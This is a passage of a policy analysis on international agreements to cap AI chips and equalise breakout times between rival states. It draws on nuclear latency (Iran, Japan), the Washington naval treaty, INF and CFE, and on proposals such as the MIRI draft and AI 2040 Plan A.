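The uncertainty matters because so little enrichment work remains. With further enrichment, the missing uranium would be enough for about ten bombs. A hidden plant with 500 of Iran's oldest centrifuges, a tenth of what the deal allowed, would take about seven weeks to make the material for the first bomb. Iran would then have to build the weapon, which would take longer, especially after the losses of the past 18 months.

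In June 2026 Grossi said that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). Weiss reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. At a press conference in Vienna in November, Grossi said that the IAEA couldn't say where the material was or what had happened to it (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي*, in Arabic). Inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power station. Iran now wants a wider political agreement before it lets inspectors return to other sites, while Grossi wants to restore access in small technical steps without waiting for one.

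Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections can reveal too much about a state's defences, and Iran's refusal fits that explanation. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said that the request to visit damaged sites was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. Iran also objects to a new American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. It argues that nobody can demand inspections while its programme and staff face killings and sabotage, according to News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab*. These objections suit a government that may have something to hide, but a state that had hidden nothing could raise them too.

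### Whether latency deters, provokes or pays

A state might want a short breakout time because it deters attackers or because other states will offer it benefits not to go further. Levite and Dalton looked for these motives in historical cases, and their best evidence is for the second. Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and obtained American help with civil nuclear energy, as well as a tacit promise of protection. Italy drew American attention to a weapons project that it shared with France and Germany, and later gained a part in NATO's arrangements for sharing American nuclear weapons.

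Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, used data on diplomatic events to study how the United States treats latent states. They found that its overtures correlated significantly with a state's possession of openly acknowledged, laboratory-scale plants. They argue that a state's unclear intentions can give Washington a reason to seek cooperation with it, though not in every case. The correlation doesn't establish this, because the United States may have been friendlier to countries it already trusted with nuclear technology.

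The evidence on whether nuclear latency deters attacks is mixed. Fuhrmann's 2024 book, *Influence Without Arms*, uses statistics and case studies to argue that latency can deter attacks and bring influence, but can also cause conflict and arms races. The statistics on deterrence are hard to interpret because many latent states are American allies. Japan and Germany, for example, may be safe from attack mainly because of their alliances with the United States, and not because they have plutonium or centrifuges.

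Iran is a strong case against relying on a short breakout time for protection. It had one for years, and its enemies bombed it twice. Levite and Dalton think Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb had left them exposed, especially when they compare Iran's fate with North Korea's. Other states may therefore decide to cross the threshold quickly, but they may also decide to stay well away from it. It is too early to tell which response will spread.

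Israel was slow to attack Iran, however. In 2012 its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a public red line at uranium enriched to 20 per cent. Iran passed it by a wide margin in 2021, but Israel did not attack openly for another four years, until it concluded that Iran was moving beyond the threshold. Levite and Dalton found the same hesitation in the United States, which debated how to stop China from getting the bomb in the 1950s and 1960s without settling on an answer, and was just as indecisive about North Korea from the late 1980s.

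These delays suggest that the response times in the running example are optimistic. Israel had the aircraft, good intelligence and a red line it had set itself, and it still took years to act. An AI agreement that allows four months for a response depends on governments deciding much faster than this, perhaps against a stronger opponent. They might do so if they agreed in advance on what counts as a violation and how to respond. But Netanyahu had announced his red line in advance, and that didn't speed up the decision much.

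### Why Japan can be close and Iran could not

Japan and Iran would look similar if compared only by breakout time, and Japan has far more weapons-usable material. Other governments treated them so differently mainly because of Japan's alliance with the United States, its record with inspectors, and what they believed it intended.

Japan's alliance with the United States reduces its need for a bomb and gives Washington a way to influence it. In 1988 Washington consented to Japan's enrichment and reprocessing. But an alliance isn't enough by itself, since the United States has not given South Korea, also an ally, equivalent permission. Levite and Dalton note that many South Korean politicians openly want the ability to build nuclear weapons, which makes other governments doubt that the country wants enrichment and reprocessing only for energy.

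Inspectors have checked Japan's plants for decades and have concluded that its nuclear material is in peaceful use. Iran hid its enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and built another inside a mountain at Fordow. Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted some of the closest inspection any country has had, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. The United States still left the deal, so good inspection, like an alliance, was not enough to keep an agreement stable.

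Beliefs about intent probably made the largest difference, but they can change. Japan has publicly committed not to have nuclear weapons, and there is little public evidence that it plans to build any. Its government began reviewing that commitment in 2025, which caused protests at home. In 2024, the former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation compared its nuclear programme to a car whose parts were all ready. Levite and Dalton explain that once Iran had reached the threshold, American assessments of the danger depended mostly on what analysts thought Iran's leaders wanted.

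Whether a state accepts another's short breakout time also depends on the relationship between them. The United States tolerates Japan's short breakout time because it expects to be on Japan's side, while China has complained for years about Japan's plutonium. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be between rivals, so neither government could rely on an alliance to make the other's advantage acceptable.

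Inspections are easier to carry over to such a relationship. Brazil and Argentina, regional rivals that had both built enrichment plants outside international inspection, set up a joint agency in 1991 whose inspectors check each country's nuclear material. In the years before, their presidents had visited each other's enrichment plants. But the two countries had similar abilities, neither seriously expected a war with the other, and both had recently returned to civilian rule. Their case is a better example than Japan, but their rivalry was much friendlier than the one between Washington and Beijing.

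Rivals can also make their intentions clearer by avoiding work that has no peaceful explanation. Levite and Dalton suggest that states should be able to show a commercial need for their sensitive nuclear plants, and should disclose more as those plants grow. Levite and Dalton would check whether separate activities fit together as a path to a weapon, and whether each makes sense for its stated purpose. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent looked suspicious by this test long before anyone could prove that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

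The test would be much weaker for AI. A large training cluster has an obvious commercial purpose, and no known level of computation is equivalent to 60 per cent enrichment. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead the development of AI and that its economic value is already clear, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. They also argue that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a state can retaliate after any attack, and they see no similar plateau for AI. A rival might therefore find an AI head start of a few months harder to tolerate than a nuclear one. Because of these differences, the nuclear record is a better guide to how governments behave than to what an AI agreement should measure.

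Two nuclear-armed rivals are also much less likely to bomb each other's programmes the way Israel and the United States bombed Iran's. The United States considered stopping China's nuclear programme before China had any bombs, and still didn't attack.

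## Setting unequal caps and reductions so that breakout times match

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal chose a breakout time first, then worked back to how many centrifuges and how much uranium Iran could keep. The same method works for chips. Solving the breakout formula for the number of chips gives each state's cap:

chips allowed = W / (target time − set-up time) − hidden chips

Here W is in chip-months, and the formula assumes that the state gets no new chips during the breakout.

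In the running example, where W is a million chip-months, equal caps of 100,000 chips would let A break out two months sooner than B, because A needs one month to set up and B needs three. For both to have a breakout time of 13 months, B can keep 1,000,000 / (13 − 3), or 100,000 chips, and A can keep 1,000,000 / (13 − 1), or about 83,000.

Nobody knows W, the amount of computation the forbidden capability takes. Each cap is proportional to W, but the ratio between the caps doesn't depend on it. A's cap is five-sixths of B's for a target of 13 months and two-thirds for a target of seven months. Two governments could therefore agree on the ratio before they agree on W. However, the breakout times match only if the caps are based on the correct W. If the true W is a tenth of what the governments assumed when setting caps for a 13-month target, A would break out in 2.2 months and B in four.

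If B may be hiding 50,000 chips, its declared cap falls to 50,000. This penalises an honest B, which would then need 23 months to break out. Hidden chips are a bigger problem for A's cap. If inspectors lose track of 2 per cent of A's five million chips, the missing 100,000 exceed its whole allowance. The formula then gives a negative cap, so no limit on declared chips can keep A's breakout time at 13 months.

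Matching breakout times may also require deeper cuts than safety does. With 167,000 chips, A has a breakout time of seven months, which leaves the other parties just enough time to detect a secret violation and respond. Cutting A further, to 83,000 chips, removes its six-month head start over B and gives the other parties more warning. Whether that is worth halving A's remaining stock depends on how much B fears losing a race.

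### Who loses under each rule

| Rule | A's chips | B's chips | A's breakout time | B's breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5 million | 100,000 | 1.2 months | 13 months |
| Common ceiling, which both reach | 1 million | 1 million | 2 months | 4 months |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 3 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 3 months | 6.3 months |
| Both cut by 90 per cent | 500,000 | 10,000 | 3 months | 103 months |
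| A cuts to B's level | 100,000 | 100,000 | 11 months | 13 months |
| Matched breakout times | 83,000 | 100,000 | 13 months | 13 months |
| B builds up to A's level | 5 million | 5 million | 1.2 months | 3.2 months |

Equal percentage cuts hurt B the most, even though they sound fair. They leave A with 50 times as many chips as B, and A's head start grows from about a year to more than eight years. A's breakout time hardly changes, because most of it is set-up.

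A common ceiling above B's present stock lets B add chips. Under a ceiling of a million chips, A gives up four-fifths of its stock, while B can build up until its breakout time falls from 13 months to four. The small state C could build up too, which would cut its breakout time from 16 years to months. An agreement could prevent this by freezing C's stock at its present level, but C would have a grievance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to have any. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), critics could attack a chip agreement as the same kind of unfair divide, and importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it.

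The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 set national caps on how many advanced chips most countries could import. Data-centre companies could exceed the caps if they met security and reporting standards, and American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rule set no cap on the United States itself, and the Trump administration repealed it that May. The rule shows that a government can write unequal caps, but other countries never agreed to it.

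If B could build up to A's level, A would not have to give up any chips and B would be less afraid of being left behind, but nobody would then have time to respond to a breakout by either state.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) reaches a similar result by modelling a follower six months behind a leader that has paused. At first the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. A follower with the leader's computing power, relying on its own research, needs only 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, because a secret project has to be exposed sooner. In Gan's example, monitoring that would take 31 months on average to expose a secret project is enough against the weaker follower. Against the stronger one it would have to take less than 12 months, but neither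 country would pay for anything faster than 18. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible at the start. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and his follower is trying to catch up with a paused leader, which is a nearer goal than a forbidden capability. The stronger follower would probably still be harder to deter if the numbers were different.

### Capping factories as well as stocks

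A cap on stocks alone would not restrain a state with large chip factories. If a state makes p chips a month, and t is the target time minus the set-up time, its cap becomes:

chips allowed = W / t − p × t / 2 − hidden chips

Suppose B's factories matched Huawei's present output of about 73,000 H100-equivalents a month. The formula would then give B a cap of minus 265,000. Even if B scrapped every chip it owned, it would break out in about eight months. B could keep 75,000 chips if its factories made no more than 5,000 a month.

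B still has to replace worn-out chips. If a chip lasts about five years, a stock of 100,000 needs roughly 1,700 new ones a month, and allowing for these replacements lowers B's cap by only about 8,000 chips. B would therefore lose little by accepting a rule that lets factories replace old chips but not add to the total, unless it wanted a chip industry for its own sake, as China does.

The rule would also have to cover the factories that supply A. If A is the United States, most of these are in Taiwan, which Beijing would not accept as an ordinary party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan never joined the NPT in its own right, but it lets the IAEA inspect the plants under a three-way agreement with the United States.

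### Battleships at five to three

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at a rate that strained all three budgets. At the Washington conference, they and France and Italy agreed to stop. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) capped capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, none of the five would start a new capital ship for ten years. The United States agreed to scrap 28 named ships, 13 of them unfinished. Britain gave up 24, including four that it was building or had only planned. Japan gave up 16 and dropped plans for eight more.

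The British and Japanese liked the pause in building but objected to the ratio, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The Japanese delegates were divided over the ratio. It was close to the existing balance, since the ships Japan kept at first came to 301,000 tons, 60 per cent of the American figure. Japan mainly lost its plans to catch up.

Three things made that loss bearable:

- The United States had to cut too. Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, saw that a smaller American fleet would be less of a threat in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.
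- The United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases on most of their Pacific islands. This helped a Japanese fleet that expected to fight near home, and it cost Japan no tonnage.
- Without a treaty the balance would probably have got worse for Japan. The naval officer Isoroku Yamamoto thought that American industry could outbuild Japan by more than five to three, as the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* recounts.

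Yamamoto's reasoning applies to China. The United States has about seven times as many chips as China, but Nvidia's output is about 26 times Huawei's. Freezing the present ratio would therefore be better for China than several more years without limits, unless its factories grew much faster than Epoch AI expects or it could import chips freely. Even so, a Chinese leader would have to justify permanent second place to people at home.

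Japan's leaders eventually stopped defending their lower limit. In the 1930s opponents of the ratio prevailed within the navy, and Japan demanded an equal ceiling, which the other powers refused. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, as Time reported. The matched caps in the running example would give the United States the lower number, and American politicians might dislike that as much as Japan's did.

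The treaty's timetable allowed three years to build a replacement battleship. A state that left would have given about five years' warning before it had a new one, so an unequal ratio was fairly safe while it lasted. But A could put its five million chips to forbidden use in weeks, so a ratio by itself would give B much less protection than Japan had.

### Missiles, tanks and the build-down

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union could accept the larger cut partly because both sides ended at zero, so neither government had to justify a lower limit than the other's, and partly because American missiles in West Germany could reach its territory within minutes. Both governments also kept thousands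 of other nuclear weapons. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile and complaining that China, which had never signed, could build such missiles without limit.

An agreement can't eliminate AI chips without ending most uses of AI, but it can ban training runs above a limit. Scher and colleagues propose banning runs above 10^24 FLOP for every party. This would leave breakout times as unequal as before, because A would keep its chips.

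The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, set equal ceilings for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, including 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO had roughly 25,000 tanks there and the Warsaw Pact roughly 33,000, so the Soviet side had to cut far more. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted this because he wanted to spend less on the army and his alliance was already falling apart. Before signing, the Soviet Union also moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits didn't apply. A state could similarly move chips to a country outside an AI agreement in the months before inspectors made their first count.

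The CFE ceilings stayed in force after the balance they were meant to create was gone. The Warsaw Pact dissolved within a year of the signing, and several of its members later joined NATO. The parties negotiated a revised treaty with national limits in 1999, but NATO countries wouldn't ratify it until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

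A build-down offers a gentler way to make unequal cuts. Ronald Reagan adopted the idea in 1983 from a group of US senators, including William Cohen and Sam Nunn. Each side could modernise its nuclear forces but would have to retire more old warheads than it added. It would retire two for each new warhead on land-based missiles with several warheads, and three for every two new warheads on submarine missiles, with a minimum overall cut of about 5 per cent a year. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Its force relied on large land-based missiles, so the two-for-one rate would have fallen mainly on it. By the end of the year it had also suspended the arms talks over the new American missiles in Europe.

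A build-down suits chips in one respect, because owners replace them every few years anyway. But the exchange rate would have to be set in computing power rather than the number of chips. If A retired two chips for each new one, and the new ones were three times as powerful, its total computing power would grow by half. The pace of the cuts is also a problem. At 5 per cent a year, A would need about 80 years to get from five million chips to 83,000. Halving its stock every year would take about six years, but at that pace the cut would hurt almost as much as an immediate one.

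Reductions also need verified destruction, since a state could report chips as scrapped and hide them. The Washington treaty gave navies six months to make a condemned ship useless for war and 18 months to finish scrapping it. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts a broken or surplus chip as working until inspectors certify that its owner has destroyed it.

### Paying the side that gives up more

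Nearly all the chips removed under matched caps would come from A, whereas freezing stocks would take away B's chance to catch up. Either party might therefore ask for compensation, but they would need different kinds.

In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) explain why money is a poor way to get the state that is behind to stop racing. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to keep paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to compete, and the laggard knows this from the start. In their model, sharing technology works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. Their historical example is the NPT, under which states that give up the bomb get help with civilian nuclear power.

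They also find that when the prize for winning is large, a bargain may need a gap that is neither too small nor too large. If caps left B 103 months from a breakout, A would have no reason to keep sharing anything, while matched caps would preserve B's threat. But shared technology can shorten B's breakout time, so the caps would have to account for that.

China might value AI models for ordinary use more than help towards superintelligence. Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence. Scher and Thiergart suggest access to the previous generation of American models as possible compensation, which would fit that aim. But the US government is wary of selling even hardware. According to Fudan University, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after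 Trump's May 2026 visit to China that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States.

It is harder to see what China could offer the United States in return for cutting more. It could offer trade concessions, inspections of its chip factories and a cap on their output. The cap might be the most valuable, because it would protect the United States from slowly losing its lead. The United States would then be in Iran's position, giving up equipment in return for promises the other side could quickly withdraw. A safer schedule would pair each round of cuts with a round of concessions.

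Private companies own most American chips, so the US government would also have to pay those companies. Scher and colleagues point out that the Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it compensates the owners. At the 2025 price of an H100, buying 31 million H100-equivalents would cost almost a trillion dollars. Newer chips cost less for the same computing power and used chips lose value, but the total would probably still be hundreds of billions of dollars.

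### Whether the United States would accept deep cuts

Suppose the forbidden capability takes 10^29 FLOP and the target breakout time is 23 months, China's present breakout time on the rough estimates given earlier. China could keep its five million chips, but the United States would have to go from 36 million to about 4.5 million, a cut of 87 per cent. If the capability takes only 10^27 FLOP and the target is a year, the caps fall to about 91,000 chips for the United States and 111,000 for China, a cut of more than 97 per cent for each.

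The Washington treaty is weak evidence that the United States would agree to this. The United States gave up more unfinished battleships than any other country, but battleships earned no money and Congress was tired of paying for them. AI chips earn money for some of the country's largest companies, and customers use them every day.

A cap of 4.5 million chips would return the United States to roughly its stock at the end of 2024, if that stock has grown at the worldwide rate. Companies could still run existing models, but they would have to ration them among many more users than in 2024, and prices would rise. The cut would also affect AI in science, medicine and driver assistance, which have little to do with superintelligence. At 91,000 chips, most of today's commercial AI would have to shut down. Scher and colleagues accept that their milder plan would impose costs on industry and financial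 markets. They considered decommissioning the existing chips and the supply chain, which might make a breakout take a decade or more, but chose to keep the chips and monitor them.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also prefers monitoring to deep cuts, and its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". In its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China pause the most advanced development for several years while their chip stocks keep growing. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, report that about 99 per cent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

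This would be far easier to sell in Washington, but monitoring can't prevent an open breakout, and A would still need only 1.2 months.

Retiring chips is the most dependable answer to that problem, since a new president can't bring them back with a signature. Making A's set-up slower may be a cheaper way to lengthen its breakout time. If A kept all five million chips but needed a year to make them fit for a large training run, its breakout time would be 12.2 months. A could, for example, remove the fast connections between chips, which large training runs need much more than small commercial jobs do. The Washington treaty similarly let each navy turn two condemned ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them, and the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* survived this way. But nobody has shown that a determined government would need a year to reconnect its chips, and some commercial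 uses would also suffer.

The United States would almost certainly refuse to destroy most of its chips today. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for even a milder agreement doesn't exist. That could change if American leaders came to fear their own systems as much as China's. Without that fear, they might still accept a limit on new chip production, along with measures that slow the set-up of the chips they already have. If the forbidden capability takes as little as 10^27 FLOP, a production limit would hardly lengthen the American breakout time, which would then depend on how long set-up takes.

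## Consolidating chips at known sites that rivals could disable

An agreement can make a breakout harder while letting a state keep most of its chips, by specifying where the chips are kept and who can switch them off. In the running example, A needs 1.2 months for an open breakout and the others need four months to respond, so A's margin is −2.8 months. Caps lengthen A's breakout time, while known sites and shut-off devices mainly shorten the others' response time. If B could disable A's data centres within a week of seeing A leave the agreement, A's margin would be about one month, even if A still had five million chips when it left.

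### How the MIRI draft gathers the chips

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments would first locate chips by making owners report them, tracing sales records, looking for unusual power use, and drawing on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites of about 10,000. They are unsure whether sites of about 1,000 could be found, and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

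Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. It would also give the treaty's technical body a register of these chips, update it every 90 days, and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A large data centre could stay where it is, under the same private owner, if inspectors had access. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

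Smaller groups of chips could stay outside the declared sites, but nobody could merge or network them into a group above the limit. A's covert margin falls to zero if it can hide about 167,000 chips, and collecting that many would take more than 10,000 groups of the permitted size.

Inspectors would then check that the chips at declared sites run existing models and do not train forbidden ones. They could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. The technical body could also slow the connections between chips, since large training runs need fast ones. If these checks didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to power the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

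Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The draft gives the United States and China powers that other parties lack. For any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. Each government could therefore block the other's medium-sized runs, and everyone else's. A surprise visit to a suspected secret site would need both governments' consent, as the first members of the agreement's council. Either could refuse a visit to its own territory, while France or the United Arab Emirates could not. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to check on each other with their own intelligence services as well, which would partly make up for a refused visit but would not give inspectors access to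 the site.

### Why the draft keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues admit that keeping the chips may leave breakout times too short for others to step in. Decommissioning could lengthen breakout times to a decade or more, but their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI models, which makes the agreement easier to accept. They think inspectors can track chips and check their use, and they are optimistic that good verification and the will to enforce the rules would stop a rogue state.

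Consolidating chips at known sites is a reasonable answer to secret violations but a much weaker one to open violations, which the draft acknowledges its methods for detecting secret work do not prevent. Against an open breakout, the draft relies on export controls, then sanctions, and force as a last resort. Consolidation makes force more practical because a known site is easier to disable. But A would finish its breakout long before sanctions hurt, so stopping it would depend on whether another state was willing to attack A's data centres within five weeks.

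Their notes on withdrawal describe stronger measures, which they left out of the draft:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's.
- Every new chip could have a lock that needs continuing approval from several governments. If a state left the agreement, the others could stop approving its chips.
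- Key data centres could stand in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

The draft allows devices that would let the council disable chips remotely when it can't verify compliance. But the council acts by consensus, so neither the United States nor China could use such a device against the other.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project built its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, around measures of this kind. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American government makes good decisions throughout while other governments pursue their own interests, and the two countries delay superintelligence until 2040.

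Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, describes a deal in which the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They then move nearly all chips to licensed data centres that each side can audit. Existing companies keep training models there, under a shared ceiling on capability that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at AI systems about as able as the most brilliant humans, and use them to work on making more powerful systems safe.

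The main concern about cheating under the plan is chips that nobody finds. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent hidden. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, says that a well-run Chinese project might secretly divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. On the estimates for the end of 2026, 1.5 per cent of China's chips is 75,000 H100-equivalents, while 0.5 per cent of the world's is 250,000. Including three months of set-up, China would need 16 months to do 10^27 FLOP with the smaller number and seven with the larger.

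According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If chip numbers and algorithms did not change, the project could perform roughly 10^28 FLOP in a decade with the smaller stock of chips and 3 × 10^28 with the larger. The claim therefore holds only if the dangerous capability requires at least that much compute.

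The plan also limits economic growth, though growth could still be fast by ordinary standards. Powerful AI would make economies grow at double-digit or even triple-digit rates. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year and a Chinese one by 100 per cent, which would leave the American economy about nine times as large after ten years. The parties would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them monitor.

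Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says the stock of chips would keep growing, by about a hundredfold by 2033. *Five counterintuitive insights* justifies this growth on the grounds that governments can guard chips more easily than ideas. With plenty of computation, developers could also use safer but less efficient methods. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement instead preferred tight limits on the supply of chips while algorithms keep improving, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years.

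The parties would publish how they train their most advanced models, which would give the weaker side much of the stronger side's know-how. According to Rodriguez and Cox, letting other companies and countries catch up is one of the plan's principles.

More chips would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, so the plan includes ways to disable or destroy them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, lists shut-off switches held by the rival, new data centres in third countries, or both. The United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada. American forces couldn't defend a site in Mongolia against China, but American staff could destroy the chips as they left, and Chinese staff could do the same in Canada. Each side would then fall back on a reserve of chips kept in "cold storage". *Five counterintuitive insights*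 proposes that the reserves be small enough not to frighten anyone and in proportion to the balance before the deal.

### Who would have more to lose

Suppose A and B can each permanently disable the other's declared chips. If A breaks out, B disables A's chips, and A retaliates, each is left with only the chips it had hidden.

| | A's breakout time | B's breakout time | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
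| Nobody uses a switch | 1.2 months | 13 months | A by 11.8 months |
| Declared chips off, each hid 1.5 per cent | 14.3 months | about 56 years | A by over 50 years |
| Declared chips off, A hid 20,000 and B hid 50,000 | 51 months | 23 months | B by 28 months |

The switches remove A's advantage in declared chips, but the two states remain unequal because of their hidden chips. If inspectors miss the same percentage in both countries, A has 50 times as many hidden chips as B and its head start grows. If B is so much better at hiding chips that it has more of them hidden than A does, B has the head start.

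A switch would still give B an important advantage, because B could wait until A actually left the agreement before acting. In the earlier comparison, B could stop A only by attacking early and on suspicion. A would gain nothing by switching off B's chips first, since B doesn't need working chips to use its own switch. B would therefore have less reason to start a war over a doubtful report.

A would lose nearly five million chips, while B would lose fewer than 100,000. B could also threaten to use its switch in a dispute unrelated to AI, such as one over Taiwan if B were China, and A's threat in return would be much weaker. The arrangement would therefore be a large concession by A, and A's government would probably want something outside AI in exchange.

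The size of the reserves matters as much as the switches. Reserves in proportion to present stocks would have the same effect as the equal percentage cuts discussed earlier. If A and B each kept a tenth, A's head start would grow to more than eight years. B would be better off with reserves at the matched caps, 83,000 chips for A and 100,000 for B, but A would then lose 98 per cent of its chips in a collapse and B none. The parties could therefore lose the same percentage of their chips or end up with equal breakout times, but not both.

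The result also depends on how fast each country can make new chips. Suppose the forbidden capability takes 10^29 FLOP and both countries lose all their chips. If the United States received everything Nvidia now makes, it would need about 11 months to break out, while China, with Huawei's present output, would need about 55. If both kept their existing chips, the American head start would be about 17 months instead of 44. Destroying the stocks would therefore help whichever side can replace them faster. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips, could wipe out the American advantage, but if the agreement collapsed without a war, China would be worse off than if both sides had kept their chips.

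### If a government seizes a site or a host changes sides

A government can expel inspectors from a data centre on its own soil at any time. Under the MIRI draft, the chips would probably still work, so the government could use them at once. If a rival held an off switch, the chips would stop within minutes.

Foreign sites near a rival would also protect against the owner seizing its own chips. If the United States kept chips in Mongolia, it couldn't use them for a long training run, because China could overrun the sites before the run finished. *Five counterintuitive insights* argues that sites far from the rival would be more dangerous, because the two sides might fight over them, the owner might hold them, or neither side might bother to destroy them.

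The arrangement depends on the owner destroying its chips before a rival captures them. If A kept 2.5 million chips near B's border and B captured them intact, B's breakout time would fall from 13 months to 3.4. A would have slowed its own breakout and given B most of what it lacked. A switch that let A disable the chips from home would reduce this risk, so the two measures work better together.

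The two proposed hosts also differ. Canada is an American ally and shares a long border with the United States. Mongolia lies between China and Russia, and Russia would be an outsider with its own interest in the chips. China would have the military advantage in Mongolia in any case, but if Mongolia sided openly with Beijing, local police and staff could also help China, perhaps allowing it to seize the sites before the Americans had time to act. If Canada fell out with Washington, the United States could still reach the Chinese sites there. Mongolia changing sides would therefore hurt the United States more than Canada changing sides would hurt China.

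A host might also want the chips for itself, as C did in the earlier example. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient sites, although host governments have their own interests and leverage. He expects them to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology and security guarantees, as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would over the chip supply.

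Astral Codex Ten answers that other countries would get data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. It adds that their participation isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. That may be true of building superintelligence, but the plan needs a host country. Trump's November announcement against American data centres abroad would rule out the American half of the arrangement for now.

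### Objections to the controls

The MIRI draft would centralise computing and track researchers, and an authoritarian government could misuse both. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. They would keep the inspectors' powers narrow and under the control of several governments. They note that the American nuclear regulator already stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, which is a good precedent for inspecting data centres but not for interviewing scientists or monitoring where they work.

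Plan A rejects surveillance of researchers, but it will eventually have to deal with algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to one chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Astral Codex Ten concedes that stopping this progress entirely could take measures that look authoritarian, which is one reason the plan aims to finish within a few decades.

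Critics also worry about false alarms. The MIRI draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request. All of this would fit within A's 1.2 months. But if A sat on the council, it could block a finding that it had violated the agreement. If B alone could disable the chips, A could not veto the decision, but nobody would be in a position to correct B if it was wrong.

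*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related criticism of Plan A, that each side could destroy the other's chips if it was willing to lose its own, but the plan has no real procedures for making decisions. *Five counterintuitive insights* offers a partial reply, that governments that can see each other's rules can negotiate until they match. This could work for deciding what training to permit, but it would help less in the first days of a crisis, when someone has to decide whether a dead camera means a power cut or a breakout.

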